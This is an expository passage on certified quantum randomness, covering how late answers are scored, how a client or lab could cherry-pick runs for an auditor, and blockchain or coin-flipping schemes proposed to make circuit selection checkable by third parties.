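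The new experiment also dealt with a form of withholding. In the earlier experiment, the client discarded every batch of circuits that failed or arrived late, about half of the total. A dishonest server could try to exploit such a rule by reporting a failure whenever its results were unfavorable. In the new experiment, the client recorded every late answer as a string of zeros and gave it the worst possible score, so delays could only hurt the server. Only 53 of 23,651 answers were late.

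This evidence convinces the client because the client knows when it chose each circuit and when each answer arrived. An auditor who receives the records afterwards can't tell whether the client and the server prepared them together. A laboratory acting as the client can also run the procedure several times and show the auditor only the run it prefers, just as it can restart an enclave.

*Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for third parties to check the randomness. A hash of the latest block on a blockchain determines the circuits, so nobody can prepare answers in advance, and the server must post its answers to the blockchain before a deadline. The verifier accepts the first run posted after a time it has specified, to prevent the client from choosing among several runs. Yeoh and colleagues acknowledge that whoever produces the block may be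 able to bias its hash.

*Applications of Certified Randomness* suggests that several organizations could instead choose the circuits together by flipping coins. If one of them is honest, the others can't steer the choice towards circuits whose answers the server has already prepared. A draw among 1,000 programs needs only ten bits, which an ordinary beacon can supply far more cheaply than the quantum method. Beacon operators have more reason to consider that method, because it could let users check that the operators hadn't computed the values in advance.
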